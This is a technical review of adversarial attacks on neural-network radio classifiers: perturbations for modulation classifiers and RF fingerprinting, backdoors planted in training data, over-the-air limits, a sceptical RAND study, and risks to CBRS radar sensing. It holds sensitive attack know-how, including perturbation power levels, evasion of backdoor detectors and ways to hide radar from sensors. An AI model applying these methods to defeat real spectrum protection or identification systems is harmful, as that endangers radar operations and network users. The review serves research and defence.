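Linearity less reliably explains what happens inside a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial samples to networks being too linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this assumption in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, using image networks built from piecewise-linear parts. They divided the straight line from an image to its FGSM version into segments on which the gradient is constant. A strictly linear network would have one segment, but they found many. In one set of tests, a typical line in the FGSM direction had 1.36 times as many segments per unit of length as a line in a random direction. On average, the gradients along the line differed from the starting gradient by more than 250 per cent.

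These results are compatible with the √n rule as an estimate of how close the nearest error is. However, they show that the starting gradient can't be used to calculate the score at the end of a step, and they help explain why PGD, which keeps recomputing the gradient, outperforms FGSM. The figures of 24 and 33 dB illustrate scale and are not predictions for a real radio network. Researchers still dispute why trained networks have such boundaries, and Kindermans and Staats list several rival explanations.

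### The first attacks on modulation classifiers

Work on adversarial attacks against radio classifiers largely dates from 2018, when Sadeghi and Larsson, in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, attacked a network trained on RML2016.10A. They proposed two measures of perturbation strength, the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR). In decibels, PNR is PSR plus SNR, so at an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation at −10 dB PSR is exactly as strong as the noise. Sadeghi and Larsson regard perturbations at or below the noise level as practically imperceptible to the receiver.

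Researchers with full knowledge of the network computed a separate perturbation for each signal. They tried every wrong label and kept the perturbation that needed the least power. Perturbations about as strong as the noise made the network misclassify every signal at all three SNRs they plotted, and much weaker ones still reduced accuracy considerably.

They then removed some of the attacker's advantages. To build a universal perturbation, they collected the gradient directions of a set of example signals and took the direction these had most in common. This took 0.3 seconds of computing, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for the earlier method. At −10 dB PSR, the perturbation halved the network's accuracy, while Gaussian noise of the same power did much less damage. They also computed a perturbation on a surrogate with a different architecture and shifted it randomly in time so that it was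 no longer aligned with the signal. This perturbation worked nearly as well. An attacker might therefore need neither the target's weights nor precise timing, although these experiments were simulations using synthetic signals.

### A fingerprinting system under attack

The most thorough published test on recorded signals comes from Ma and colleagues, who attacked the radio fingerprinting system described earlier. They recorded two groups of ten transmitters that use LoRa, a low-power protocol for sensors, in an office over five months, with the receiver two metres away and in plain view. They trained a convolutional network (CNN) and two types of recurrent network (LSTM and GRU), which process the input as a sequence and carry a memory from one step to the next. All three were more than 92 per cent accurate on recordings from different days.

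Against an attacker with full knowledge of the CNN, accuracy fell from 97.6 to 5.2 per cent at −30 dB PSR. Noise of the same power had hardly any effect. Other headline figures from the paper belong to quite different power levels and assumptions:

| Attack | Network attacked | PSR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, full knowledge, any wrong label | CNN | −30 dB | Accuracy falls from 97.6% to 5.2% |
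| PGD, full knowledge, one chosen device | CNN | −30 dB | 21.3% labelled as that device |
| PGD, full knowledge, one chosen device | CNN | −25 dB | 71.6% labelled as that device |
| PGD, full knowledge, one chosen device | CNN | −5 dB | 98.9% labelled as that device |
| Universal, network and training data unknown | LSTM | −30 dB | 88.2% wrong |
| Universal, different network and devices | GRU | −25 dB | More than 75% wrong |
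| Universal, different network, devices and days, late start | CNN | −18 dB | 81.7% wrong |

Impersonating a chosen device takes far more power than causing any error. At −5 dB, the perturbation has nearly a third of the signal's power and is no longer small. The success formula also appears to count packets that really came from the chosen device as successes. With ten devices, those packets alone would give a success rate of about 10 per cent without any attack, so the 21.3 per cent at −30 dB would overstate the attack's effect.

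The success rates given for a PSR of −54 dB need particular caution. The text reports 87.2 per cent for FGSM and 96.2 per cent for PGD against the CNN at that level. It also states that success rises with power, yet PGD's result at −30 dB, with about 250 times the power, corresponds to a lower rate of 94.8 per cent. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, had earlier reported 92.7 and 94.6 per cent at −40 dB with a smaller CNN, whose accuracy fell to 1.4 per cent at −35 dB. Together, the results support severe damage at −30 to −40 dB, but the −54 dB figures are best left out of any risk estimate.

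The 2023 experiments also showed that natural noise can help an attacker. At −40 dB PSR, PGD caused the GRU to misclassify 42.2 per cent of packets at an SNR of 50 dB and 91.3 per cent at 20 dB. At 20 dB, the perturbation had a hundredth of the noise's power. Noise too weak to change a label may still move a signal closer to the decision boundary, so that a smaller perturbation is enough to change the label.

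### Transfer to unknown networks and devices

An attacker who cannot inspect the target can train a surrogate and hope that the target shares its weaknesses. Ma and colleagues computed universal perturbations on six networks, two of each type, and tried each on all six. Perturbations transferred almost perfectly between the recurrent networks, which misidentified 87 to 90 per cent of packets. No universal perturbation caused much more than 90 per cent error, because a strong one makes the network assign every packet to a single device, which is correct for the tenth of packets that came from that device.

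Transfer to and from the CNNs was weaker and less regular, with success rates between about 49 and 87 per cent when the surrogate and the target differed. Ma and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in architecture, but their results only partly support this, and architecture alone is a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer. The two CNNs differed by just two layers, yet perturbations transferred between them caused errors on only 57.4 per cent of packets in one direction and 52.3 per cent in the other. The same perturbations caused errors on 65 to 86 per cent of packets when applied to the recurrent networks.

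The perturbations also remained effective months later. A universal perturbation prepared from recordings made in August and September 2022 caused errors on about 84 per cent of packets with the CNN at −16 dB, and the rate only fluctuated on recordings from late December and early January. Success fell only modestly when the target system was one trained on the second group of transmitters.

Ma and colleagues also modelled an attacker who has to hear a packet before interfering with it. A LoRa packet opens with eight repetitions of a known pattern, each about a millisecond long at these settings. The attacker used the first two repetitions to synchronise, then lost up to another millisecond to delay. The shortened perturbation worked better than an unsynchronised one but worse than a complete one, though extra power made up much of the difference. Timing mattered more for this fingerprinting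 system than for Sadeghi and Larsson's modulation classifier, where it had little effect.

The 81.7 per cent figure combines all these handicaps. The perturbation came from a GRU trained on the first group of transmitters and caused errors in a CNN trained on the second. This was at −18 dB, where noise of equal power caused errors on about 0.4 per cent of packets. The paper's conclusion gives 80.5 per cent, without explaining the difference. The attacker still knew the protocol and how the system prepares its input, and trained on recordings from the same kind of receiver, although Ma and colleagues describe the attacker as having almost no prior knowledge. The transmitters in the second group were all the same model, which also made up half of the first group.

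In all of these experiments, software added the perturbation directly to the classifier's input, and nobody broadcast it. The input was a processed spectrogram, so the PSR is a ratio of spectrogram values, not transmitted powers. The delay was simulated on stored recordings. The results show how fragile the networks are, but whether an attacker could deliver the same change over the air depends on the channel and the receiver.

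### Why test scores and duplicate classifiers reassure less

In Ma and colleagues' tests, the same CNN with the same weights scored 97.6 per cent in one case and 5.2 per cent in another. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, is the relevant measure against an attacker, and high ordinary accuracy is no substitute for it.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes are possible. A designer might accept a classifier that sometimes confuses 16QAM with 64QAM, because both are permitted in the band and the confusion does no harm. Under random faults, a dangerous confusion that never appears in testing is probably rare, but an attacker can aim for it. When Ma and colleagues made each of the ten transmitters the target in turn, at −5 dB, PGD led the networks to label most packets as coming from the target. A risk assessment that multiplies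 the harm from each mistake by its frequency in testing would miss this threat.

An attacker can also use a universal perturbation to cause the same error on packet after packet, for months in these recordings. The perturbation leaves no broken component for a technician to find, and a threshold on the classifier's score may not catch the errors. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' image tests, FGSM caused errors on 89.4 per cent of the inputs, and the network's average confidence in its wrong labels was 97.6 per cent.

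Duplicate classifiers can fail in the same way as the repeated "no radar" labels described earlier. Suppose three classifiers decide between "radar" and "no radar", each wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the system follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time. If a shared perturbation makes each classifier wrong 80 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong about 90 per cent of the time even if the errors were still independent, which is worse than using a single classifier. If all three always failed together, the majority would be wrong 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single classifier.

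Goodfellow and colleagues also found that averaging several models did not significantly reduce their vulnerability. Using different architectures may help somewhat, as the uneven transfer to the CNNs suggests, but measuring how much requires testing the actual networks. A check that does not depend on a trained network, such as a cryptographic key or a second physical sensor, is more promising because the perturbation is not designed to defeat it. Designers can also train a network on adversarial samples, which changes its weights rather than the system around it.

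### Backdoors planted during training

An adversarial sample exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, whereas in a backdoor attack the attacker creates the weakness. The attacker adds a particular pattern, the trigger, to some of the training signals and gives them all the same false label. The network learns the real task, but it also learns to give that label to signals containing the trigger. It then performs normally until the attacker transmits the trigger.

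Salmi and Bogucka (2025), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, simulated a trigger that looks like a common hardware fault. Power amplifiers clip a signal when its amplitude exceeds a limit. The simulated attacker slightly raised the amplitude of samples near the limit, so that the amplifier clipped them, and relabelled them as a chosen modulation. With 5 per cent of the training symbols altered, the trigger produced the chosen label about 95 per cent of the time at an SNR of 8 dB. Two earlier backdoor methods needed 12 and 15 per cent of symbols altered to perform as well. On signals without the trigger, accuracy stayed within about 2 per cent of that of an untouched network, so an acceptance test on clean data would probably not detect the backdoor.

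Three established detection methods also failed. Neural Cleanse looks for a label that an unusually small change can produce, and it flagged none. STRIP disturbs an input and checks whether the label stays suspiciously constant, but signals with and without the trigger gave almost identical results. Activation clustering searches the network's internal values for a separate group of altered signals, but it found no clear one.

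In a second paper, *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026), the same researchers estimated which stretch of a signal most influences the classifier and put the trigger there. Against a CNN, the trigger produced the chosen label 68.7 per cent of the time at −16 dB SNR and 80.3 per cent at 16 dB. It also worked on two other types of network, again without lowering accuracy on clean signals. The paper calculates its poisoning ratio of about 4 per cent from the share of samples altered within a signal, so the figure is not comparable with the 5 per cent of training symbols in the first study. Its results for Neural Cleanse and STRIP match those of the first study almost exactly despite the different triggers, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmation.

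Unlike an adversarial sample, a backdoor requires some access to the training data. Salmi and Bogucka stress that their attacker never has to break into the stored signals, because the distortion arises before transmission. But someone still has to change the training labels, which suggests an insider, a contractor or a contaminated dataset from outside. An operator can reduce the risk by controlling where the training data comes from and who labels it, as the FCC's advisory council recommends for AI in general. Retraining from scratch on trusted data should remove a backdoor altogether, but it would leave the network about as vulnerable to adversarial samples as before, because they don't depend on tampering with the training data.

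## What survives transmission through a real radio channel

An attacker outside the receiver has to send an adversarial perturbation by radio, and noise, reflections, filters and clock errors all alter it on the way. How much they degrade it depends largely on where the attack starts.

### Three starting points

*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) distinguishes attacks at the classifier's input, at the signal's own transmitter and at a separate transmitter.

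In an attack at the classifier's input, the attacker changes the numbers just before the classifier processes them. The perturbation doesn't pass through a radio channel, so the attacker can compute it from the exact signal, noise included, and deliver it intact. But the attacker must first break into the receiver's software or the computer network behind it, and an intruder with that much access could often overwrite the label instead. Flowers and colleagues consider such direct-access attacks useful for finding a classifier's worst case but less realistic as a threat.

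A sender can add the perturbation to its own signal at the transmitter to mislead an eavesdropper, as in Wen and colleagues' simulations. The sender knows that signal, so it can align the perturbation with it perfectly. Both travel the same path, so the channel weakens or rotates them in the same way. But the sender has to know the eavesdropper's classifier or find a good substitute. It also can't predict the eavesdropper's tuning error, the noise at its antenna, or when its software starts cutting the signal into pieces. The sender's amplifier may distort the perturbation, the eavesdropper's filters may remove part of it, and the intended receiver also gets it.

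Hiding someone else's radar from a sensor is harder still, because the attacker has to use a separate transmitter. Besides the classifier, the attacker needs to know the radio path to the sensor and either the radar's signal or a universal perturbation that works without it. The perturbation also has to arrive at the right time and phase. At 3.5 GHz the wavelength is 8.6 centimetres, so lengthening the path by 2.1 centimetres rotates the perturbation by 90 degrees relative to the signal. In the linear classifier of the previous section, a perturbation rotated by 90 degrees does not change the score, and one rotated by 180 degrees strengthens the correct label. The two transmitters' clocks also differ slightly. A difference of one part in a million at this frequency is 3.5 kHz, enough to rotate the perturbation by about 160 degrees during 128 samples taken at a million a second.

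A separate transmitter has some advantages. It can use a directional antenna to target the classifier with little effect on the intended receiver, and one unit can provide cover for several small devices that have little battery power. Flowers and colleagues described this kind of attack but did not test it.

### Bit error rate instead of human eyesight

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually require a change too small for a person to notice. That requirement doesn't suit radio waves, which people don't normally look at. A sender gains little by hiding the modulation if the message is garbled, so Flowers and colleagues instead measured the bit error rate at the intended receiver.

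*Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) proposed a similar limit, calling a perturbation imperceptible if the receiver's filters and error correction can remove it well enough to keep the bit error rate close to normal. Their example is a sender trying to evade a jammer that attacks only BPSK signals because many packet preambles and acknowledgements use BPSK. The sender wants the jammer's classifier to label the signal QPSK while the intended receiver still decodes it as BPSK. At the time, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller considered it unclear whether adversarial samples kept their effect over the air.

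The bit error rate constrains only attackers who need the link to work. An attacker using a separate transmitter may not care whether the link breaks, so the attacker's limits are power and the risk of discovery.

Flowers and colleagues first measured the effect without a channel. They trained a small convolutional network on RML2016.10A and attacked it using FGSM with full knowledge of its weights. At a PSR of −10 dB, accuracy fell below that of random guessing. Gaussian jamming, which is random noise, had to be about 8 dB stronger, or 6.3 times as powerful, to do the same damage. That is far less than the 24 dB advantage the linear calculation gives for an input of 256 numbers. FGSM takes only one step, so a multi-step method such as PGD would probably have a larger advantage over jamming.

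They also trained three copies of the network on inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, the longest input gave the best accuracy. It lost its lead once the perturbation exceeded −55 dB, and above −15 dB the shortest input was the most accurate and the longest the least. This fits the √n rule, because a longer input gives the attacker more numbers to change. Lengthening the input to improve accuracy on clean signals may therefore make the classifier easier to attack.

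### What the sender pays

The next tests added the perturbation at the transmitter and passed the combined signal through a simulated noisy channel. BPSK worked best for the sender. With a perturbation at −8 dB, the sender needed about 2 dB (58 per cent) more transmit power to keep the bit error rate that an unaltered signal has at an SNR of 10 dB. An eavesdropper with a very high SNR misclassified nearly every signal, but one with an SNR of 10 dB still classified 20 per cent correctly. To reduce that to zero, the sender had to strengthen the perturbation to −4 dB and raise its transmit power by about 4 dB, to 2.5 times the original. For QPSK, the sender also needed about 4 dB more power to push the classifier's accuracy below 20 per cent.

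Denser modulations fared much worse. The sixteen points of 16QAM lie close together, so a perturbation can easily push a symbol onto a neighbouring point. At −4 dB, about 16 per cent of the bits were wrong before the simulation added any noise, and the attack would often have hurt the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper. Signals using 8PSK, which has eight phases, contained bit errors at −8 dB even without noise. The sender could add error-correcting code, but that would use some of the link's capacity. Flowers and colleagues suggest that when an eavesdropper already receives the signal poorly, transmitting at lower power or steering the beam away may work better than a perturbation.

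Imperfections in the eavesdropper's receiver also protected its classifier. A tuning error of 0.1 per cent of the sample rate, which rotates the signal by 46 degrees over 128 samples, raised accuracy under attack by about 10 per cent. The network had learned to tolerate errors ten times as large on clean signals. With a −12 dB perturbation, starting the eavesdropper's window four samples (half a symbol) late raised accuracy by 20 per cent. An attacker can design a perturbation that tolerates such shifts, as Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation did, but they easily weaken one computed for a single exact window.

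Noise weakened the attack for three of the four modulations tested. In one BPSK example, noise with half the power of the perturbation was enough to restore the correct label on average. In the fingerprinting experiments, by contrast, noise made the attack easier. The results probably differ because the attacker in those experiments computed the perturbation from a signal that already contained the noise, whereas here the noise arrived afterwards and the attacker could not allow for it.

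Flowers and colleagues simulated the transmitter, channel and receiver in software, although they describe their attacks as over-the-air. The simulated channel included noise and frequency error but not fading, which matters most when the perturbation and the signal travel by different paths.

### Designing a perturbation for the channel

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, added fading and put the attacker at a separate transmitter. They wrote the received signal as

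r = Hₜx + Hₐδ + n

where x is the legitimate signal, δ is the perturbation and n is noise. Hₜ and Hₐ describe how the paths from the legitimate transmitter and from the attacker change the strength and phase of each sample. Sadeghi and Larsson's attack in effect assumed that Hₐ changed nothing. When Kim and colleagues put that attack through simulated fading and path loss, weak perturbations did hardly more damage than no attack.

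One remedy is to divide each sample of the perturbation by the channel's effect on it, so that the intended shape arrives, but this wastes power on the samples that the channel weakens most. Suppose a perturbation has two samples of equal size, and the channel passes one at full amplitude and the other at a tenth. For both to arrive equal, the attacker has to send the weakened one with ten times the amplitude, which uses 99 per cent of the power. Kim and colleagues' better method corrects the phase of each sample but puts more power where the channel is strong. In the two-sample example, it would move a linear classifier's score about five times as far with the same total power. In their simulations, it clearly outperformed the first method and substantially reduced the classifier's accuracy.

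Both methods assume that the attacker knows the channel exactly. Kim and colleagues then removed the attacker's knowledge piece by piece:

- If the attacker knew the channel but not the signal, a universal perturbation built from 40 example signals still worked well.
- If the attacker knew the signal but only the statistical distribution of the channel, the attack was significantly weaker. Knowing the channel was therefore worth more than knowing the signal.
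- If the attacker also had to use a surrogate with the same architecture but different weights, the result was similar to that of other attacks with limited channel knowledge.
- If the surrogate had one extra layer, a strong perturbation did about as well as an attack that ignored the channel.

Whether an attacker can learn the channel depends on the target. A base station transmits, so a nearby attacker can measure its signal and, if both directions use the same frequency, estimate the channel back to it. A monitoring sensor that only listens provides no such signal.

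A perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver whose location gave it a different channel. The attacker could fool both with a single transmission only by designing it for both channels together, so each additional receiver makes the attack harder.

The simulations made the attack easier by assuming that the perturbation arrived synchronised with the signal. But they may also have overstated its difficulty, because the fading model gives every sample its own value, whereas a real channel often changes little over 128 samples. On such a channel, an attacker might need to estimate only one or a few values instead of 128.

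### Physical limits in Wi-Fi sensing

A larger comparison of attacks with and without physical limits comes from Wi-Fi sensing. Wi-Fi receivers routinely measure how the channel changes the signal at each frequency, and a neural network can use these measurements to recognise nearby people or their activities. The network classifies people rather than transmitters, but an attacker has to get a perturbation through the same kind of receiver.

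Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, attacked five types of network on four public datasets, at perturbation strengths from −40 to −5 dB. They ran each attack twice, once without restrictions and once with the perturbation smoothed across neighbouring frequencies, successive moments and adjacent antennas to imitate how real channels vary. The success rates below are averages. For attacks computed separately for each input, the averages cover all the networks and strengths.

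| Attack on activity recognition | Dataset | Unrestricted | Physically constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the network | NTU-Fi (laboratory) | 53.5% | 27.1% |
| Full knowledge of the network | CSI-Bench (homes and offices) | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Surrogate network | NTU-Fi | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| Surrogate network | CSI-Bench | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| Universal perturbation at −10 dB | NTU-Fi | 59.1% | 30.3% |
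| Universal perturbation at −10 dB | CSI-Bench | 72.3% | 20.5% |

The limits also made the attacks slower to compute. Against one recurrent network, the time per sample rose from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds, while the success rate fell from 98.4 to 30.3 per cent.

By contrast, attackers with full knowledge of the network had little success against systems that identify people. Their average success rate changed only slightly under the limits, from 8.2 to 7.0 per cent on one dataset and from 2.2 to 5.4 per cent on the other. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that identification is much more resistant than activity recognition. But they counted an attack on identification as successful only if it produced a chosen wrong name, whereas any wrong answer counted as a success in attacks on activity recognition. The harder goal set for attacks on identification may explain much of the difference.

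The constrained figures are also uncertain as estimates of real attacks, because the experiments added the perturbations to stored measurements in software instead of transmitting them. The smoothing partly reflects how natural channels look, and an attacker need not follow it. A transmitter can change its signal abruptly from one frequency to the next, at the risk of looking suspicious. But the tests left out synchronisation and the receiver's automatic gain control, both of which could make a real attack harder. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that unrestricted attacks can overstate the danger, by a factor of two to four in the activity tests.

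### What has been through the air

Published attacks are often called "practical" or "over-the-air" even when no antenna was involved. Some other experiments use real recordings, but ones made in easy conditions. In their review of earlier fingerprinting work, Ma and colleagues mention one attack on signals collected through a wired setup. Another included fading only in simulation, and its classifier was just 61 per cent accurate before the attack.

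*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) used real radios but no computed perturbation. The laboratory had four legitimate software-defined transmitters, a receiver acting as the access point, and an attacker's radio about two metres from that receiver. No pair of radios had a direct line of sight. The fingerprinting network reached 99.95 per cent accuracy in training, but when the time and place changed, it labelled one transmitter as another 98.71 per cent of the time. The attacker recorded the legitimate signals during training and later used the recordings to pose as a registered device, succeeding in 95.96 per cent of cases.

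That success rate warrants some caution because the network had no label for unknown devices. The description of the test data also suggests that the network received the attacker's recordings directly. If so, the test left out the distortions that the attacker's transmitter would have added during a replay, which are what a fingerprinting system should detect.

Some attacks on Wi-Fi sensing have used real transmissions. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes cite WiAdv, which spoofed gestures with radios that transmit and receive at the same time, and an attack by Li and colleagues that altered Wi-Fi preambles to corrupt the receiver's channel estimate. These attacks make it plausible that a crafted signal can steer a neural network through a real receiver, but they do not show how much power an attacker would need to make a modulation classifier or a radar sensor fail.

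The main results therefore rest on quite different kinds of test:

| Work | Task | How the altered signal reached the network |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and colleagues | Modulation classification | Direct input, then simulated noise, timing and frequency errors |
| Kim and colleagues | Modulation classification | Simulated fading, path loss and noise |
| Ma and colleagues | Radio fingerprinting | Added to processed recordings of real devices |
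| Gopalakrishnan and Hailes | Wi-Fi sensing | Added to stored measurements, with and without physical limits |
| *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* | Radio fingerprinting | Real recordings, with no computed perturbation |

### The sceptical case

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by the US research organisation RAND, argues in detail that the danger is smaller than the academic literature implies. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable object from the US military, which searches with cameras, imaging radar and signals intelligence and uses AI to process the data from all three. The study covers only attempts to hide things, not decoys or false alarms.

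Zhang and colleagues first object that the most effective attacks require the target's weights, and that an enemy without them has to collect data and train a surrogate. In their own test, however, lacking this knowledge made the attack only modestly less effective. An attacker with full knowledge of a simple image classifier reduced its accuracy from 73 per cent to 8 per cent, while one who knew neither its architecture nor its training data reduced it to 18 per cent. They considered both results sufficient to disrupt operations, though they noted that the attacker's images may have closely resembled the defender's.

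Getting the perturbation to the sensor was a greater obstacle. Patterned patches designed to hide a Jeep from a drone's camera reduced detection almost to zero when software added them to the images. Printed patches worked only at certain distances and failed once the drone rose above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The study also found that an enemy with a suitable radio emitter could create false radar images that mislead people as well as AI, and so would have little reason to use a perturbation that misleads only AI.

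The signals-intelligence test supports the argument that simpler methods can be more effective, but it concerns voices rather than radio signals. Zhang and colleagues used a neural network that recognised speakers in Mandarin recordings with 82 per cent accuracy, and compared four ways to alter the audio:

| Change to the recording | Speaker recognition accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Quieter | 75% |
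| Computed adversarial perturbation | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate by 10 per cent significantly degraded recognition without a noticeable change to the ear. But the adversarial method was built to fool a network that transcribes speech, so the comparison understates what an attack designed for speaker recognition might do. Zhang and colleagues cite a newer method, FAKEBOB, that attacked speaker recognition systems without knowledge of their inner workings and succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time when played through the air. Those tests used loudspeakers and microphones close together in quiet rooms.

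Zhang and colleagues also sent voice recordings over a small software-defined radio. The adversarial recordings failed to produce the intended transcription, but the software couldn't transcribe the unaltered ones either, because they arrived with too much static. The test therefore can't show whether an adversarial perturbation would survive a link clear enough for the software to transcribe ordinary recordings.

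None of these tests involved jamming a radio classifier, but the 8 dB difference that Flowers and colleagues found allows a rough comparison. If 1 watt of adversarial perturbation could disable a classifier, plain noise would take about 6.3 watts. The noise jammer needs no surrogate, no knowledge of the channel and no synchronisation. Errors in phase and timing could easily weaken the adversarial attack by more than 8 dB, so plain jamming looks like the better choice for someone who only wants the classifier to stop working.

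The last sceptical argument is that an attack on one type of sensor leaves the others unaffected. A patch that hides a vehicle from a camera does not hide it from radar. Zhang and colleagues did not test a combined system, and they warn that a simple majority vote among sensors may fail. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but two of the three failed to identify the pedestrian correctly. The software also discarded its record of the pedestrian's movement whenever the classification changed, which happened at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Zhang and colleagues recommend tracking each object over time, whatever its current label.

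For radio identification, this protection depends on whether another sensor can check the same thing. Radar can confirm that a drone is present, but a camera can't tell BPSK from QPSK. Using receivers at several locations is a more general option, and Kim and colleagues' simulations suggest that it would help unless the attacker knows the channel to each receiver.

### How well the replies hold up

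Measurements at the classifier's input support one defense of this research, that a computed perturbation needs less power than jamming. Ma and colleagues' fingerprinting networks failed under perturbations at power levels where noise had almost no effect. The power an attacker must transmit also depends on distance. A perturbation at −20 dB PSR takes a hundredth of the legitimate transmitter's power if both are equally far from the receiver and use similar antennas. In open space, received power falls with the square of distance, so an attacker ten times farther away would need as much power as the legitimate transmitter. Errors in the channel estimate would raise the required power further.

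Concealment is a stronger reply, because jamming is easy to notice when it raises the noise level across the band. Zhang and colleagues' results support this to some extent. When they plotted the statistical properties of the altered voice recordings, the static, quiet and slowed versions formed separate groups, while the adversarial ones were much harder to distinguish from the originals. They wrote that the method could be extremely effective for concealment if an enemy could deliver it. For radio signals the evidence is mixed. Flowers and colleagues plotted a box-shaped FGSM perturbation on a BPSK signal. It was easy to recognise in the Q samples but much less so in the I samples, because BPSK carries its data in the I samples. Direction-finding equipment might also locate a separate transmitter, even if its signal is faint.

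A perturbation can also give the attacker some control over which error occurs, whereas noise causes whichever error is easiest. Existing tests suggest that this control is hard to achieve. Ma and colleagues' attack needed a strong perturbation to impersonate a chosen device reliably, and attempts to impersonate a chosen person in the Wi-Fi tests mostly failed even at −5 dB. In Flowers and colleagues' BPSK example, the wrong labels stayed within the same family of modulations. But an attacker doesn't need this control against a sensor that reports only "radar" or "no radar", because any error on a radar signal is the dangerous one, a report of "no radar".

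Surrogate models let attackers design perturbations without inside knowledge of the target. They work well when software adds the perturbation directly, as in the fingerprinting experiments and RAND's image test, but appear much weaker once channel effects are included. In the Wi-Fi tests, surrogate attacks on activity recognition under physical limits succeeded only 3.5 to 5 per cent of the time, averaged over all perturbation strengths, and mostly at the higher strengths. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, using a surrogate with one extra layer removed most of the attacker's gain from channel-aware design. An attacker who can buy the same receiver as the target and test perturbations on it would avoid much of this loss, which makes mass-produced sensors more exposed than one-off systems.

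## Consequences for spectrum sharing and enforcement

Wrong labels have the most direct consequences where software acts on them without human review. One example is the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), a US scheme that lets commercial networks use the 3.5 GHz band (3,550 to 3,700 MHz) when the Navy does not need it for radar. Lujan and Fischer (2026), two US senators who want the FCC to keep the current rules, say more than 422,000 CBRS radios are active.

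### Who may transmit and who decides

The federal rules in eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* create three tiers of users. The top tier consists of incumbents, chiefly military radars but also some satellite earth stations and older broadband licensees. The second tier consists of companies with priority licences, each covering a 10 MHz channel in one county, with at most seven such channels per county. In the lowest tier, anyone with certified equipment may use whatever spectrum the other two leave free.

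Each base station registers its location with a spectrum access system, run by an FCC-approved company, which assigns the frequencies and power the base station may use. This is enough to protect a satellite earth station, because the access system has the earth station's location and can calculate how much interference will reach it. Warship radars are harder to protect this way because the ships move and the Navy does not want to publish their positions. The rules therefore bar access systems from connecting to military databases, except where the rules require it, and from storing unneeded operational details about military radars.

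Private operators run sensors along the coast that listen for radar. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's use of spectrum, wrote the tests for these sensors. *Procedures for Laboratory Testing of Environmental Sensing Capability Sensor Devices* (Sanders, Carroll and colleagues, 2017) requires a sensor to report a radar with 99 per cent probability within 60 seconds when the signal's peak power is −89 dBm/MHz. dBm means decibels relative to one milliwatt, so this is a little over a trillionth of a watt in each megahertz.

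Once a sensor raises the alert, the access system has another 300 seconds to confirm that the affected base stations have stopped or moved to another frequency. A radar can therefore face up to six minutes of interference even when everything works as intended. *Radar Detection in the CBRS Band* (Baduwal and Paudel, 2026) gives 60 seconds for detection and clearance together, but the rules allow 300 seconds for clearance alone.

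The scheme also has a fail-safe. If a sensor cannot determine whether a radar is active, it must trigger protection for its area anyway.

### Neural networks as radar detectors

A radar detector doesn't have to use machine learning. The simplest option is a power threshold, but a nearby 5G base station can exceed it as easily as a radar can. A matched filter, which compares the signal with a stored copy of a known radar pulse, works very well for that pulse but can fail when a new radar uses a different one. Researchers hope that neural networks trained on I/Q samples or spectrograms will better handle both interference and the variety of radar pulses.

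*Deep Learning for Radar Signal Detection in the 3.5 GHz CBRS Band* (Caromi, Lackpour and colleagues, 2022) reports that several radar-detection networks built at NIST all exceeded the detection requirements for sensors. The team also published the trained networks and the software that generates the radar signals. This helps other researchers check and compare results, but would also give an attacker a ready-made surrogate for any sensor built on the same networks.

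Later work has concentrated on interference, usually measured by the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), which counts other transmissions along with the noise. The certification tests require 99 per cent detection at 20 dB. Khan, Kulhandjian and Roy (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries in CBRS Band*, list earlier networks that reached 99 per cent at between 20 and 12 dB. They report the same accuracy at −5 dB, where interference and noise together are about three times as strong as the radar. Another network was 93 per cent accurate at identifying which of six radar waveforms was present.

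These results do not show that the detector would pass certification. Khan and colleagues used synthetic signals and laboratory recordings, with the transmitters one to eight feet from the receiver. All six of their radar waveforms sweep in frequency, whereas the main naval radar in the band in 2017 sent plain pulses. Their simulated radars send 100 to 200 or 20,000 to 30,000 pulses a second, but the certification tests use rates between 300 and 3,000. The experiments also do not measure resistance to an attacker, because the interference was ordinary 5G traffic.

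It is unclear whether any certified sensor uses a neural network. The rules require "approved methodologies" but don't name any, and the laboratory tests measure a sensor's output, regardless of its internal method. The FCC's *Approval and Registration of Additional Environmental Sensing Capability Sensors* (2026), which approved sensors for ten protection areas in Alaska, mentions their locations, configuration and coverage but not how they detect radar. Operators can also ask the FCC to keep parts of their filings confidential. Baduwal and Paudel still describe adapting learned detectors to real sensors as an open research problem, which is weak evidence that such detectors are not yet in routine use.

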